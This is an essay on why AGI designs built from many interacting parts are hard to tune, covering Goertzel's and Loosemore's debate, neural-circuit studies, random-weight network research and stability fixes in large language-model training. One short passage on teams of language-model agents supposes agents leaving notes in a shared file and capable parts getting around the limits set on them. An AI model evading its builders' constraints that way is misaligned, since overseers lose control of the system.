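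Biomind, Goertzel's bioinformatics firm, provides weaker evidence than Waser's remark about it suggests. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as its chief executive from 2002 to 2011, leading a team that included seven programmers and biologists. Waser mentioned "tuning" problems there without saying which component caused them or whether the team solved them. Nearly all software that learns from data needs some tuning, so these problems alone do not show that the interactions Loosemore had in mind caused them.

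In 2008 Goertzel and his colleagues launched OpenCog, an open-source successor to Novamente, and planned to build an AGI design called CogPrime on it. They still aimed to reach AGI by combining many interacting parts. In an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, the head of the Singularity Institute, Goertzel said that OpenCog integrated his own probabilistic logic method with "a bunch of other AI methods", each with its own strengths and weaknesses (Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*).

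Outsiders had difficulty judging how far this had got. In a June 2012 email quoted by Bromer (2012), Goertzel said that the team was using inference to bring the opportunistic building of structures into navigation. He thought this was relevant under his own theory of intelligence but might seem meaningless to people with other theories, just as the Wright brothers' wind tunnel tests were meaningless to people who doubted the brothers' understanding of aerodynamics. The comparison is partly fair, but the Wrights could soon test their measurements by building a glider, while Goertzel thought that an AGI project might have to wait for such a test until nearly all its parts were in place.

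The next framework in this line was OpenCog Hyperon. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) emphasises that its reasoning, program learning and attention processes should share one representation of knowledge, for example a "typed metagraph", a network in which every item has a declared type and a link can join several items or even other links. A shared representation lets one process use another's results without translating them first. It also lets one process's errors spread easily to all the others, so sharing alone doesn't settle whether the processes will help or disturb one another. The paper discusses the practical lessons for Hyperon only briefly, and it supports sharing knowledge with an argument about design rather than results from a running system.

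The move from one framework to the next also limits what anyone can learn from these projects. Webmind ran with all its modules but was too slow to tune. Novamente was unfinished at the time of the dispute, and Goertzel still called OpenCog a "proto-AGI" in 2011. The projects show how much labour such designs need before anyone can test them as a whole, but not how a completed one would behave.

### Why most of a mind might do very little

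Goertzel attributed the lack of impressive results during development to "cognitive synergy", meaning that the components of a general intelligence have to help one another for the whole to work, as he expected they would. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, imagined an AGI with ten critical components. With eight of them the system would be severely impaired, and with six or seven it might hardly do anything. They expected other workable sets of components to behave in much the same way, and they did not claim that ten was the real number.

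This pattern appears in a simple model where each of ten components doubles what the system can do. With eight components, the system has a quarter of its full ability, and with six it has a sixteenth. If each component instead added an equal amount, the figures would be 80% and 60%.

Goertzel and Wigmore then made a stronger suggestion, which they called "tricky cognitive synergy". They supposed that for any particular task, a much simpler program does better than six of the ten components working without the other four. They thought this might be because a component that has to cooperate with many others is harder to build than one that works alone, and might also have to be more complicated. In their experience with OpenCog, fitting a process tightly to the others usually took more work than preparing a similar process for use by itself. The suggestion also fits Webmind's products, which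 did better with a few simple techniques than with the whole engine.

If they are right, any test of partial progress will favour narrow programs over an unfinished AGI. They concluded that builders should not worry much about impressive intermediate results, since two-thirds of an AGI might be no more useful than two-thirds of a human brain. They added that they would love to have a good test.

Tom Michael, a reader who worked in neuropsychological assessment, found the idea familiar. He explained that some rare symptoms follow damage to one small area of the brain, whereas damage to any of several areas can impair working memory, because those areas all have to work together. Assessors can measure a patient's difficulty with planning fairly reliably but often can't tell which process has failed. This supports the claim that some abilities depend on many parts at once, but not the comparison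 with two-thirds of a brain, because the patients he described had lost particular abilities rather than all their intelligence.

The hypothesis protects a struggling project from criticism, but it also removes most of the reasons for encouragement. If a sound design and a hopeless one would both look feeble when 60% complete, nobody can tell from a feeble result which one they have. An impressive result is also weak evidence, because a simpler program might have produced it. In the doubling model, a team that adds one component a year has about 3% of the final ability after five years. An investor looking at that system can't tell whether five more components will complete it or whether it also needs an eleventh that nobody has thought of. Loosemore warned in 2007 that a design's problems might not show up in small systems, and Goertzel's hypothesis is that its strengths don't show up in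 them. If either is right, a small prototype is poor evidence about the large system.

A builder can still test for synergy between existing components. Suppose inference alone solves 10 of 100 problems and program learning alone solves 15. If their successes are independent and neither helps the other, running both should solve about 23 or 24. If the two together solve 50, they clearly help each other. Such a gain would not prove that the full set of components will make a mind. But if no two components showed one, that would be a reason to doubt that adding more would produce it. Goertzel later proposed a formal definition of cognitive synergy, partly in the hope of measuring how much of it a design has.

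### Loosemore's agreement with Goertzel

Goertzel and Wigmore called a high-level property "tricky" if it depends sensitively on the details of the underlying system. Loosemore commented under their essay that he had been calling this the global-local disconnect, and that "tricky" was more concise. He thought the sensitivity existed inside the modules as well as between them. Goertzel agreed, and said most of OpenCog's modules were tricky inside too.

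Loosemore then restated his argument in terms of smoothness. Every choice of mechanisms x produces some behaviour B(x). A builder whose system works badly wants another design y whose behaviour B(y) is slightly better. If y is close to x, ordinary tuning can find it. Loosemore believed that in some regions of the design space the nearest such y is very far from x, even though the improvement is small. Programmers working in those regions would stop making progress, and nobody would know why. He called this a "You Can't Get There From Here" trap and expected such traps to be common.

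In the earlier illustration with 300 parameters, suppose the system improves only if five particular parameters change together. Changing fewer than five of them has no effect. There are almost 20 billion ways to choose five parameters from 300, and the builder also has to find the right values for them. If each of the five changes instead brings a small improvement, the builder can find them one at a time.

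Loosemore used the same picture to defend his advice to copy the human mind. Because evolution worked by trial and error, he inferred that it had found a region of designs where small changes in mechanism often bring small improvements. He hoped that a builder who stayed close to the human design would be in that region too. But whether two designs are close depends on how someone changes them. Evolution altered genes, which affected how a brain grew, whereas a programmer alters code or the parameters of a psychological model. A small genetic change might correspond to an enormous change in the program, and a program could closely resemble human thinking without being as easy to improve.

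Goertzel answered that careful and creative analysis could find designs that work despite the trickiness, and that people and programs would then tune their parameters. He understood Loosemore to be less hopeful about analysis and more hopeful about tools for tuning very flexible designs. Loosemore said they would probably both end up doing a lot of tuning. In 2007 Loosemore had complained that Goertzel denied there was a problem, but Goertzel now said that they agreed about the trickiness and that Loosemore thought things were "even trickier than I do". They still disagreed about the degree of trickiness, which a team could in principle measure by making many small changes to a working system and counting how often its behaviour changes only slightly and how often a change helps. Neither man offered such figures, and Loosemore doubted that the ideas could become much more rigorous.

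### Looking for a fair test

Some people on the AGI list and in the comments thought better tests would solve the problem. One reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress text as much as possible. Goertzel thought competitors could make small gains by adjusting existing compression programs, while large gains might need something like a human mind, so the prize would not help much with the systems in between. Loosemore proposed asking for a system's history as well as its performance. A robot that could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen would impress him only if it could show how it had learned the skills leading up to that one. Goertzel pointed out that someone could program the finished skill and have the robot reveal it gradually. That would fool an examiner who only watched, but an examiner who also chose what to teach would be much harder to fool.

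Goertzel saw more promise in giving systems a wide variety of unfamiliar tasks, without announcing them in advance, and watching how they learned. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly until they reached a critical level of completeness, then make a large jump, followed by steady progress. Critics can check this prediction. If a plainly incomplete system improves steadily on such tasks as its builders extend it, with no jump, its abilities do not depend on the kind of synergy he described. That result would count against the hypothesis for that type of system, but it would not show that Goertzel's own designs could improve the same way.

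### Thórisson's case against building by hand

Kristinn Thórisson, a researcher at Reykjavik University, spent about a decade developing a method for building large AI systems from modules, and came to think that no such method would lead to general intelligence. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, Thórisson (2009) illustrated the problem with two systems he had worked on. One combined vision, speech and gesture so that Honda's ASIMO robot could play board games with children. The other was an artificial radio host that learned during conversations to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. His group had built systems with more than 80 modules, most of them only a few pages of code. In the two he described, removing any one module broke the system.

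He argued that a mind is large and contains many different, densely connected mechanisms. Researchers usually divide a large problem into pieces that a small team can solve in a few years. In a densely connected system, any division ignores connections that matter, so the separate solutions may never fit together. If the parts also differ greatly, understanding one helps little with the next.

Building by hand adds further limits. People can write only so many modules, and each is built to receive particular kinds of data from particular other modules. Some also contain commercial software, such as speech recognisers, that the builders can't alter. The system may learn within the limits its programmers set, but it can't reorganise itself as it learns. Thórisson thought this ruled out abilities that involve the whole mind, such as directing attention, drawing analogies between distant subjects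 and learning in any area. These need constantly changing patterns of communication, which a few large modules with fixed connections can't provide. He concluded that researchers would have to replace top-down design with programs that write their own code and organise their own architecture.

His own method had helped, and he said that it could stretch to systems with millions of lines of code running on many computers, but that the improvement over standard methods was at best linear. That would not be enough if the builders have to consider every possible one-way influence between modules. There are 6,320 such influences among 80 modules and 639,200 among 800, about a hundred times as many. A method that makes each person ten times as productive would therefore allow only about three times as many modules.

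Thórisson's argument is a problem for Waser, who wanted Goertzel to take modularity seriously. Limits on communication between parts make a large system easier to build and help keep it stable, but the argument implies that they also prevent it from becoming generally intelligent. Both could be right if the modules are only a starting point and the system can later open new channels between them, but the builders would then lose some of the stability that the limits provided.

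Thórisson's argument depends most on the claim that a mind's parts are very different from one another. If 800 modules are copies of four basic types, the builders have only 16 kinds of one-way influence between types to understand, although a large number of copies may still behave unexpectedly. Porter's proposed machine had a largely uniform architecture for a similar reason. Neural networks take this further, because people write a short description of simple units and training produces most of the differences between them. This gives some support to Thórisson's belief that people would have to leave much of the construction to the system, but his argument does not show that the system must rewrite its own program and not just adjust its settings.

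Self-construction would not remove the needle objection either, because someone still has to choose the starting program, and most starting programs will presumably build nothing intelligent. A starting program may have far fewer settings than the system it builds, which would make the search easier. But each setting may affect everything the program builds, so a small mistake at the start could do more harm than the same mistake in one hand-written module.

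### Teams of language-model agents

A more recent kind of many-part system is built from agents, which can already do a lot individually. An agent is a language model that can take actions such as running programs or searching the web. Builders often give the agents different jobs and let them exchange messages in ordinary language. They have to decide how many agents to use, which ones can communicate and which ones check the others' work. These choices are settings too, and a poor combination can waste the abilities of good agents.

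Suppose that five agents work in sequence, each is right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The team then succeeds about 77% of the time. If a check at each step corrects four out of five mistakes, the figure rises to about 95%. The agents are no better than before, so all the improvement comes from how the builders arranged them.

Agents might also interact in ways their builders did not plan, for example by leaving notes for one another in a file they can all edit. Knowing what one agent does alone may therefore not be enough to predict what a large group will do together, which is Loosemore's general warning.

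Such contacts would also weaken the kind of constraints Waser wanted. Limits on interaction can keep a system stable only if the parts cannot get around them, and the parts of a more capable system may find more ways to do so.

A team of agents is weak evidence about whether Novamente's parts would have worked together. Each agent is already competent alone, so a builder can compare the team with a single agent, remove members that do not help, and fall back on one agent if the team does worse. Goertzel's processes were meant to become generally intelligent only by cooperating, so a successful team of agents does not show that weak components can combine into a strong mind. A team that fails because its members misunderstand each other's messages does not show that Novamente would have failed, either. Novamente's processes were to work on a shared store of Atoms, which would have prevented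 some of these misunderstandings but left open Loosemore's question about what the numbers in the store meant.

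## How much of the space of settings works, and whether size changes that

Nobody measured what share of the space of settings would have worked for Webmind or Novamente, but biologists and machine learning researchers have measured this share, or something close to it, in other systems with many interacting parts.

### Neural circuits in animals

Loosemore inferred that evolution had found a region of designs where small changes often help. One way to test how exact a natural design has to be is to study small circuits of nerve cells. In crabs and lobsters, a few types of nerve cell fire in a fixed order to produce the pyloric rhythm, which moves part of the stomach. In 2004 the neuroscientists Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated millions of versions of this circuit and found that very different settings could produce much the same rhythm.

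Even this circuit has 34 settings. The model in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances* has three cells, each with nine kinds of electrical current, and seven synapses (the connections between cells). Each current and synapse has a strength to set, and trying just two values of each in every combination would take about 17 billion simulations.

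*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives a general reason for the finding. A circuit has far more settings than its rhythm has measurable features, so many combinations of settings have to produce the same rhythm. Those combinations can differ greatly. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes simulated circuits that all fired in the same order with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 settings varied over more than 94% of the allowed range.

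So evolution did not have to find one exact combination, but wide ranges do not show that a large share of combinations works. Suppose two settings can each take any value from 0 to 1, but the circuit works only if they are within 0.01 of each other. Each setting varies over its whole range among the working circuits, yet only about 2% of all pairs work.

Testing every combination of settings is possible only for models with few settings. Doloc-Mihu and Calabrese (2012), in *Exploring the relationships between neuronal parameters and network activity*, varied eight settings in a two-cell model of the circuit that times a leech's heartbeat. They ran about 10.5 million simulations, which works out to seven or eight values per setting. Testing sixteen settings at the same resolution would take more than 100 trillion simulations.

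Circuits with the same rhythm can also differ in how close they are to failure. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* points out that a disturbance, such as a current injected into one cell, can reveal differences between circuits that seemed identical. Testing a circuit only under normal conditions therefore doesn't show how robust it is. Robustness also depends on which settings change, since the pyloric rhythm tolerates changes to the synapses better than changes to the cells' own currents.

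### Networks drawn at random

The most direct way to measure what share of a neural network's settings work is to draw all its weights at random, without training, and see what it does. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues did this in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They kept only the random networks that happened to label every training example correctly, then tested them on new examples.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, re-examined this work. By their account, Chiang and colleagues found that the random networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD, the standard training method, repeatedly makes a small change to the weights in the direction that reduces the error on a few examples. Chiang and colleagues explained the similarity with the "volume hypothesis". They argued that,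 among the weights that fit the training examples, those that also work on new examples fill much more of the space than those that don't.

The tasks were tiny, because the computation this method needs grows exponentially with the number of training images. In Peleg and Hein's main test, a network had to tell handwritten zeros from sevens after fitting 16 training images. Guessing by coin toss would get all 16 labels right once in 65,536 tries on average. With 32 images, the most that Peleg and Hein used for random networks, the chance would be about one in four billion.

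Peleg and Hein also found that, in the earlier comparison, Chiang and colleagues had started SGD from weights on an unsuitable scale, which made it nearly stop as soon as the network fitted the training images. With those starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% on new images, against 82.8% for the random networks. With a standard starting scale, it averaged 96.3%, while the random networks did not improve. When Peleg and Hein further trained random networks that already fitted the training images, almost all got better. Weights that do very well on new images are therefore rare even among those that fit the training images, but SGD usually finds them.

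Peleg and Hein then varied the width and depth of the networks. Making the layers wider did not change the chance that a random network would fit the training images, or how well the networks that fit them did on new images. Adding layers reduced both. Networks trained with SGD improved with width but not with depth, although Peleg and Hein noted that deeper networks can do very well when there is more data.

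Widening a network adds many weights, but the workable share of settings stayed about the same, so the new weights can't each have needed a precise value. This matters because the needle objection rests on a simple multiplication, in which every extra setting that has to be right makes that share smaller.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, give a mathematical reason why large networks can behave this way. Suppose a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, would explain the data. Someone then picks a network of width W and depth D at random from all those that fit n training examples. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of new examples it gets wrong is very probably no more than about

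wdWD/n.

This is because a large network can do the same job as the small one in an enormous number of ways. With enough data, these make up most of the large networks that fit. Doubling W roughly quadruples the number of weights but only doubles the number of examples needed for the same guarantee. Madhow and Wang say that nobody could feasibly train a network with this method. Their theorem describes a typical network that fits, not how often a random network fits.

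### Random changes to a trained model

The largest measurement of this kind starts from pretrained language models, which have already learned to predict text. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) asked how often a random change to such a model's weights makes it better at a particular task. They also used the phrase "needle in a haystack", for models with very few improvements nearby, and used "thicket" for models with many.

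To make one random draw, they added a separate random number to every weight. The numbers came from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.005. They then gave the changed model a task and compared its score with that of the original. They defined the density of solutions as

δ(m) = Pr[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m],

where θ stands for the original weights, ε for the random change, s for the score on the task, and m for the improvement required. With m = 0, a draw succeeds if it does at least as well as the original.

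They made 500 draws for each of several Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. The tasks included GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of draws that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

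If a share p of draws succeeds, the expected number of draws up to and including the first success, E, is 1/p. One draw is always needed, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the search starts again. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

| Task | Weights in the model | Share of draws at least as good | Expected number of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.5 billion | 0% | probably more than 160 |
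| GSM8K | 32 billion | 64% | 1.6 |
| Countdown | 0.5 billion | 8% | 12.5 |
| Countdown | 32 billion | 60% | 1.7 |

The first row gives only an upper bound. If all 500 draws failed, the true share of settings that work is probably below 0.6%, but it could be far smaller. To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a searcher needs 36 draws if 8% of settings work and only three if 64% do.

Doing at least as well as the original is an easy standard, however. If random changes raised a model's score as often as they lowered it, about half of them would pass. So part of the rise from 0% to 64% may mean that random changes do less damage to large models, which would weaken the "too fragile" objection more than the "needle in a haystack" one. The smallest model solved only 0.1% of Countdown problems before any changes, so a draw could match it and still be almost useless. But Gan and Isola found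 that the share of draws that raised accuracy by 5% also increased steadily with size, and less damage alone would not explain that.

RandOpt is a training method based on random draws. It makes 5,000 randomly changed versions of a model, tests each on 200 examples, keeps the best 50 and chooses every answer by a vote among them. It was tried on seven tasks in maths, programming, story ordering and chemistry. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the score of the model OLMo3-7B-Instruct from 64.8% to 85.0%. Two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, reached 69.0% and 68.5% with the same amount of training computation. With the smallest Qwen model, for which random changes rarely brought improvements, PPO's directed search did better, reaching 14.8% against RandOpt's 8.4%.

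The comparison on the larger model favors RandOpt, since it used 50 votes per question while the other methods gave one answer. When Gan and Isola applied voting to the other methods too, those methods reached about 79%. RandOpt's best single draw also scored much lower than its vote of 50.

The draws that helped most on one task tended to do worse on others, and this specialisation increased with model size. Someone building an AGI, who needs one system that is good at everything, would therefore find fewer useful draws than the shares in the table suggest.

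Size alone did not produce a thicket. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to models without pretraining, the scores stayed close to zero at every size. They also tested 1,000 random changes to a small network whose task was to continue curves on a graph. Without pretraining, none of the changes produced a good continuation. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, some did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already continued straight lines almost perfectly, so there was nothing left to gain. This suggests that thickets need varied training data, but Gan and Isola said they could not fully explain why thickets form.

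### Whether the draws have new abilities

A changed model can score better without reasoning better. Gan and Isola checked for this on GSM8K with a Qwen model of 3 billion weights. On 12.3% of the test problems, the original model got the answer wrong and RandOpt's vote of 50 got it right. On another 19.0%, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a format that the automatic marker rejected.

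Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) questioned more of the gain in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*. They ran the published code and also got large improvements, but they got similar ones without changing any weights. A language model gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a score, and they added a fixed random number to each score. One version of the model might, for example, always be slightly more likely to choose "so" and less likely to choose "thus". They then selected the best versions and let them vote, as RandOpt does.

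On competition maths problems, this raised OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score from 63.3% to 81.3%, while random changes to the weights reached 74.7% with the same number of draws. Dufour and colleagues compared the two methods over 28 model-task combinations. They found no statistically significant difference in 22, and each method was better in three of the other six. Even a plain vote among ordinary answers from the unchanged model scored 77.7% on the maths problems. The selection step mattered more with weaker models, because too many of their ordinary answers were wrong for a vote to help.

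RandOpt's gains are therefore poor evidence that many models with new skills lie close to the original. Many of the gains may come from slightly different ways of using skills the original already had. Dufour and colleagues did not rule out useful structure in the surrounding weights. They also tested no models above 7 billion weights and did not remeasure how the share changes with size, so the evidence for that trend still comes mainly from Gan and Isola's own work.

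Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, tested single draws more strictly. They made 300 randomly changed copies of each of 18 models, kept the 20 copies of each model that did best on GSM8K, and tested those again on new questions. For six models, none of the 20 still beat the original. On average, only a fifth did. Some of the others had presumably been lucky the first time, since picking the best of 300 noisy scores usually favors lucky ones.

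They also tried nine simple behaviours, such as answering in a particular language or format, and found successful draws in only eight of the 18 models. For each behaviour, they had measured how far they could alter a trained adjustment before it lost half its effect. Random search never succeeded in the quarter of cases where this distance was shortest, but it succeeded in 17% of the quarter where it was longest. The workable share of settings therefore varies greatly between behaviours, even within one trained model.

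### Why rare settings can be easy to find

The figure of 1/p applies to a searcher who learns nothing from failed draws. Each step of SGD instead uses the slope of the error, which shows whether each weight should go up or down and how strongly.

Suppose a system has 1,000 settings, each between 0 and 1, and works only if each is within 0.01 of its own target. A random draw succeeds about once in 10¹⁶⁹⁹ tries. If the error is the sum of the squared distances from the targets, the direction of steepest descent points straight at them, and each step can move every setting a tenth of the remaining way. After 44 steps, every distance is less than 1% of what it was at the start, so the system works. A system with a million settings would also take 44 steps, although a far smaller share of its possible combinations would work.

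Neural networks allow this because calculating the slope takes little computation. Gan and Isola estimate that calculating it for all the weights at once takes about twice as much computation as running the model. Testing the weights of their smallest model one at a time would take half a billion runs.

On a smooth slope, half of all very small random changes improve the result slightly, however many settings there are. A searcher who accepts any improvement will therefore find one quickly, but hardly any random change goes most of the way to the best result. Gröger and colleagues trained a simple adjustment that adds the same list of numbers to a layer's activity whatever the input. It typically kept half its effect when they turned it by up to 50 degrees from its trained direction. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, fewer than one random direction in 10¹⁰⁰ would fall within that range, but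 training finds a good direction from examples. Across 17 tasks, these adjustments raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard method that trains about two hundred times as many numbers.

Peleg and Hein also found that the number of random draws needed to fit the training images grew exponentially as they added more images, while SGD succeeded from almost every starting point. So a tiny share of workable settings doesn't prove that a builder can't find one.

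Following a slope doesn't always work, though. The error has to change smoothly with the settings, and a small reduction has to lead towards a large one. If nothing improves until five settings change together, as in the trap Loosemore described, the slope is zero and gives no direction. Training can also fail if people choose a bad learning rate or, as Chiang and colleagues apparently did, a poor starting scale.

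A language model meets these conditions unusually well. Its error depends smoothly on its weights, and every word in its training text provides another measurement of that error. Novamente met them far less well. Its settings included choices that could not be adjusted gradually, such as which process ran next and which programs MOSES kept, and its tuners lacked a clear measure of success. Waser's objection is therefore stronger against that kind of design than against a neural network with the same number of settings.

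### The choice of architecture

All these experiments began with an architecture that people or evolution had already chosen. The biologists copied their cells and connections from living animals. The random networks had layouts that researchers had developed for recognising pictures, and Gan and Isola started from fully pretrained models. Even if a high share of the changes around a trained model are useful, that doesn't show how hard it was to reach that point, or how many other architectures would have reached it.

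The difference could be very large. Suppose one architecture in a million can support general intelligence, and half of all possible settings work in that one. Someone who drew both at random would succeed once in two million tries on average, while someone who started with the right architecture would need only two. Loosemore worried mainly about the share of architectures that work, and SGD resolves that worry only if the architecture lets the network learn whatever mechanism is missing.

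To measure how rare good architectures are, researchers would have to draw them at random, train each one and count how many became capable. Each draw would require a full training run instead of a few hundred test questions. The answer would also depend on which mechanisms the researchers had included in the list.

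## Whether more freedom destabilises a growing system, and whether constraints repair it

The fragility objection is that settings that work at one size may stop working at the next. Waser's answer was to constrain how a system's parts interact. He told Goertzel that "life exists on the boundary between order and chaos". For some neural networks, researchers can calculate where such a boundary lies. Builders of much larger networks have also published records of what went wrong as they scaled up and what stabilised training.

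### The edge of chaos in cellular automata

Waser gave no source for his remark, but the idea had become well known through work on cellular automata by Christopher Langton and Norman Packard around 1990. Langton classified each automaton by the share of entries in its rule table that produce a live cell. In the Game of Life, for example, 140 of the 512 possible combinations of live and dead cells among a cell and its eight neighbours produce a live cell, a share of 27%. Activity usually died out when the share was very low, and the grid usually filled with what looked like noise when it was close to a half. Langton found the most intricate long-lived patterns between these extremes and proposed that this region was best for computation.

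Packard then used simulated evolution to breed automata for a computing task. He reported that the successful rules clustered near the transition to chaos, which suggested that selection pushes systems towards it. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*, a 1993 re-examination of his experiment, describes how some researchers had proposed that natural selection favours organisms near such a transition whenever survival requires complex computation.

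Melanie Mitchell, who had helped to develop Copycat, ran an experiment similar to Packard's with Crutchfield and Hraber. Their paper, *Dynamics, Computation, and the "Edge of Chaos"*, reported very different results and suggested that Packard had misinterpreted his own.

His interpretation is open to doubt because the task itself favours rules in which about half the entries produce a live cell, wherever the transition to chaos may be. The task was to decide whether a row of cells started with more live cells than dead ones. Swapping live and dead throughout the row also swaps the right answer. A rule that treats the two states evenly therefore gives opposite results for any neighbourhood and the same neighbourhood with live and dead swapped, so exactly half its entries produce a live cell. This share is also a poor measure of chaos, because a rule that tells every cell to keep its present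 state has a share of exactly a half even though its cells never change.

This removes one piece of evidence for a general law, but a particular kind of system might still work best near such a boundary. Very deep neural networks do, at least when training begins.

### The layer factor

A deep network passes its input through many layers of units. Each unit adds up its inputs, multiplied by weights, and applies a function that keeps the result within limits, such as tanh, which always gives a number between −1 and 1. Before training, the weights are random. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, calculated what happens to two slightly different inputs in a wide network of this kind. At each layer, the square of the difference between them is multiplied by about

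χ = σ² × average of [φ′(h)]².

Here σ² is the variance of the weights times the number of inputs to a unit, h is the total input to a unit, and φ′(h) is the slope of the limiting function, tanh, at h. Larger weights spread the signals further apart, but they also push more units towards the flat ends of tanh, where the slope is close to zero.

Small departures from 1 matter because the factor applies again at every layer. If χ is 1.05, 100 layers multiply the squared difference by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130. If χ is 0.95, they multiply it by about 0.006. The difference itself, which is the square root, becomes about 11 times as large in the first case and shrinks to 8% in the second. (Growth stops once the two signals are about as different as unrelated ones.)

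Both cases can prevent learning. When χ is well below 1, all inputs look almost the same by the last layer, so the network can't learn to give them different answers. When χ is well above 1, two nearly identical pictures produce unrelated signals, so what the network learns from one doesn't help with the other. The training signal travels backwards from the error at the output, and its square is also multiplied by χ at each layer. The early layers therefore receive almost no correction if χ is too small and enormous corrections if it is too large. When χ is near 1, information can travel through many layers in both directions.

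Schoenholz and colleagues checked this by training networks of 10 to 300 layers on two collections of small pictures. Below the boundary, they define a depth scale of −1/ln χ, the number of layers over which the squared difference falls to about 37% of its value. Networks could be trained up to about six times this depth, where the squared difference had shrunk by a factor of about 400. For χ = 0.95 the limit is 117 layers, so a 100-layer network is still just trainable. The limit is 57 layers for χ = 0.9 and nearly 600 for χ = 0.99.

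The fragility objection is correct for these networks. As the builder adds layers, the range of safe values for χ shrinks towards 1. At 100 layers χ can be as low as 0.94, but at 1,000 layers it has to be at least 0.994, so a setting that works in a shallow network can fail in a deep one. Adding randomness makes this worse, as with dropout, a common technique that switches off randomly chosen units during training. Schoenholz and colleagues found that switching off 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

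However, the safe range can be calculated. Schoenholz and colleagues derived it from the rules for individual units and the spread of the weights, a small exception to the global-local disconnect that Loosemore expected in systems with many nonlinear parts. The derivation works because random weights average out in a wide layer. It doesn't describe what the network learns later, and their version covered only fully connected networks whose activation functions have upper and lower limits. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019) reports that researchers later extended the analysis to most commonly used architectures.

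### Jumps in error during large training runs

Starting near the boundary doesn't guarantee that a network stays there, because training changes the weights. In 2022 Google reported that the error of its language model PaLM had repeatedly jumped during training. The engineers went back to a saved copy from before each jump and skipped some of the data that followed. When they trained a different saved copy on the same data, no jump occurred, so the jumps came from the combination of particular data with a particular state of the network.

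Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, traced a similar problem in its models to "attention", in which each word (or piece of a word) gives the others a score and draws more information from those with high scores. Most language models use attention, including the one with just over a trillion weights described in Moonshot's report *Kimi K2* (2025). If one word scores 2 and the only other word scores 1, the first gets about 73% of the attention. If the scores are 200 and 100, it gets practically all of it, and the network can hardly learn to shift attention to the other word.

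Moonshot wanted to use Muon, a training method that helps a model learn more from the same amount of text than the usual method does, but makes these scores explode more often. In a trial with a model of 53 billion weights, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention unit after every training step. If that score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the two sets of weights whose product determines it. For example, if the largest score is 400, QK-Clip halves both sets to bring the score down to 100. It leaves the other units unchanged, because only a few units develop scores that are too large.

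With this limit in place, *Kimi K2* reports that the full model trained on 15.5 trillion pieces of text with no jumps in error. The largest scores stayed at the cap of 100 early on, then fell to a normal range after about 30% of training, so the network later stayed within the limit largely without intervention.

The cap might not be enough under other conditions. In tests on small models, *Musec* (2026) found that training with Moonshot's method began to deteriorate as the learning rate (the size of each training step) increased, while training with the paper's own method stayed stable. At one high learning rate, Moonshot's method did better than plain Muon but still oscillated. This is weak evidence about a trillion-weight model, because *Musec* proposes a rival method and its models were far smaller. But it suggests that limiting the attention scores removes only one cause of instability.

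The report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that combines several remedies for instability. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, also trained models on the scale of a trillion weights and found stability a significant challenge. Its models are "mixtures of experts", which contain many subnetworks and a router that sends each piece of text to a few of them. The router and the rest of the network normally change together, so each has to adapt to changes in the other. DeepSeek found that training became steadier if the router's choices were computed in advance and stored for later use. The system uses stored choices only when it detects a jump in error. It then goes back to a slightly earlier point in training, uses the stored choices for a while, and returns to normal. DeepSeek also limited certain values inside the subnetworks to between −10 and 10 throughout training.

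Goertzel's chain of tuners would have the same difficulty if every tuner worked at once. DeepSeek's builders reduced this difficulty by letting one part lag behind. DeepSeek adopted both remedies because they worked in its training runs, an approach closer to the experimental method Loosemore recommended than to deriving remedies from theory.

Smaller models seem to need less of this. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run with a rule to skip five steps whenever the training signal became abnormally large. The rule took effect only twice in about 64,000 steps. A milder limit on the signal applied to 0.16% of steps after the initial phase, and the paper attributes these cases to odd batches of text rather than general instability.

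Developers have more reason to publish successful runs than failed ones, so these reports don't show how often the remedies fail. The remedies also depend on builders being able to save the whole system during training and go back after a fault. Novamente would not always have had this advantage, because restoring an old copy of an AGI doesn't undo what it has already done in the world.

### Giving a network more freedom to mix

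In most deep networks, each layer adds its result to what it received and leaves the original in place. This is a "residual connection", and it can be written

x_new = x + F(x),

where x is the signal entering the layer and F(x) is what the layer computes. The original x can pass through a hundred layers without being multiplied by anything, so there is always a route on which the factor is exactly 1.

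In *Hyper-Connections*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced this fixed route with an adjustable one. They widened the single signal into several parallel streams, and the network learned during training how strongly to connect features at different depths. They reported significant improvements over ordinary residual connections in language models, and similar gains on image tasks.

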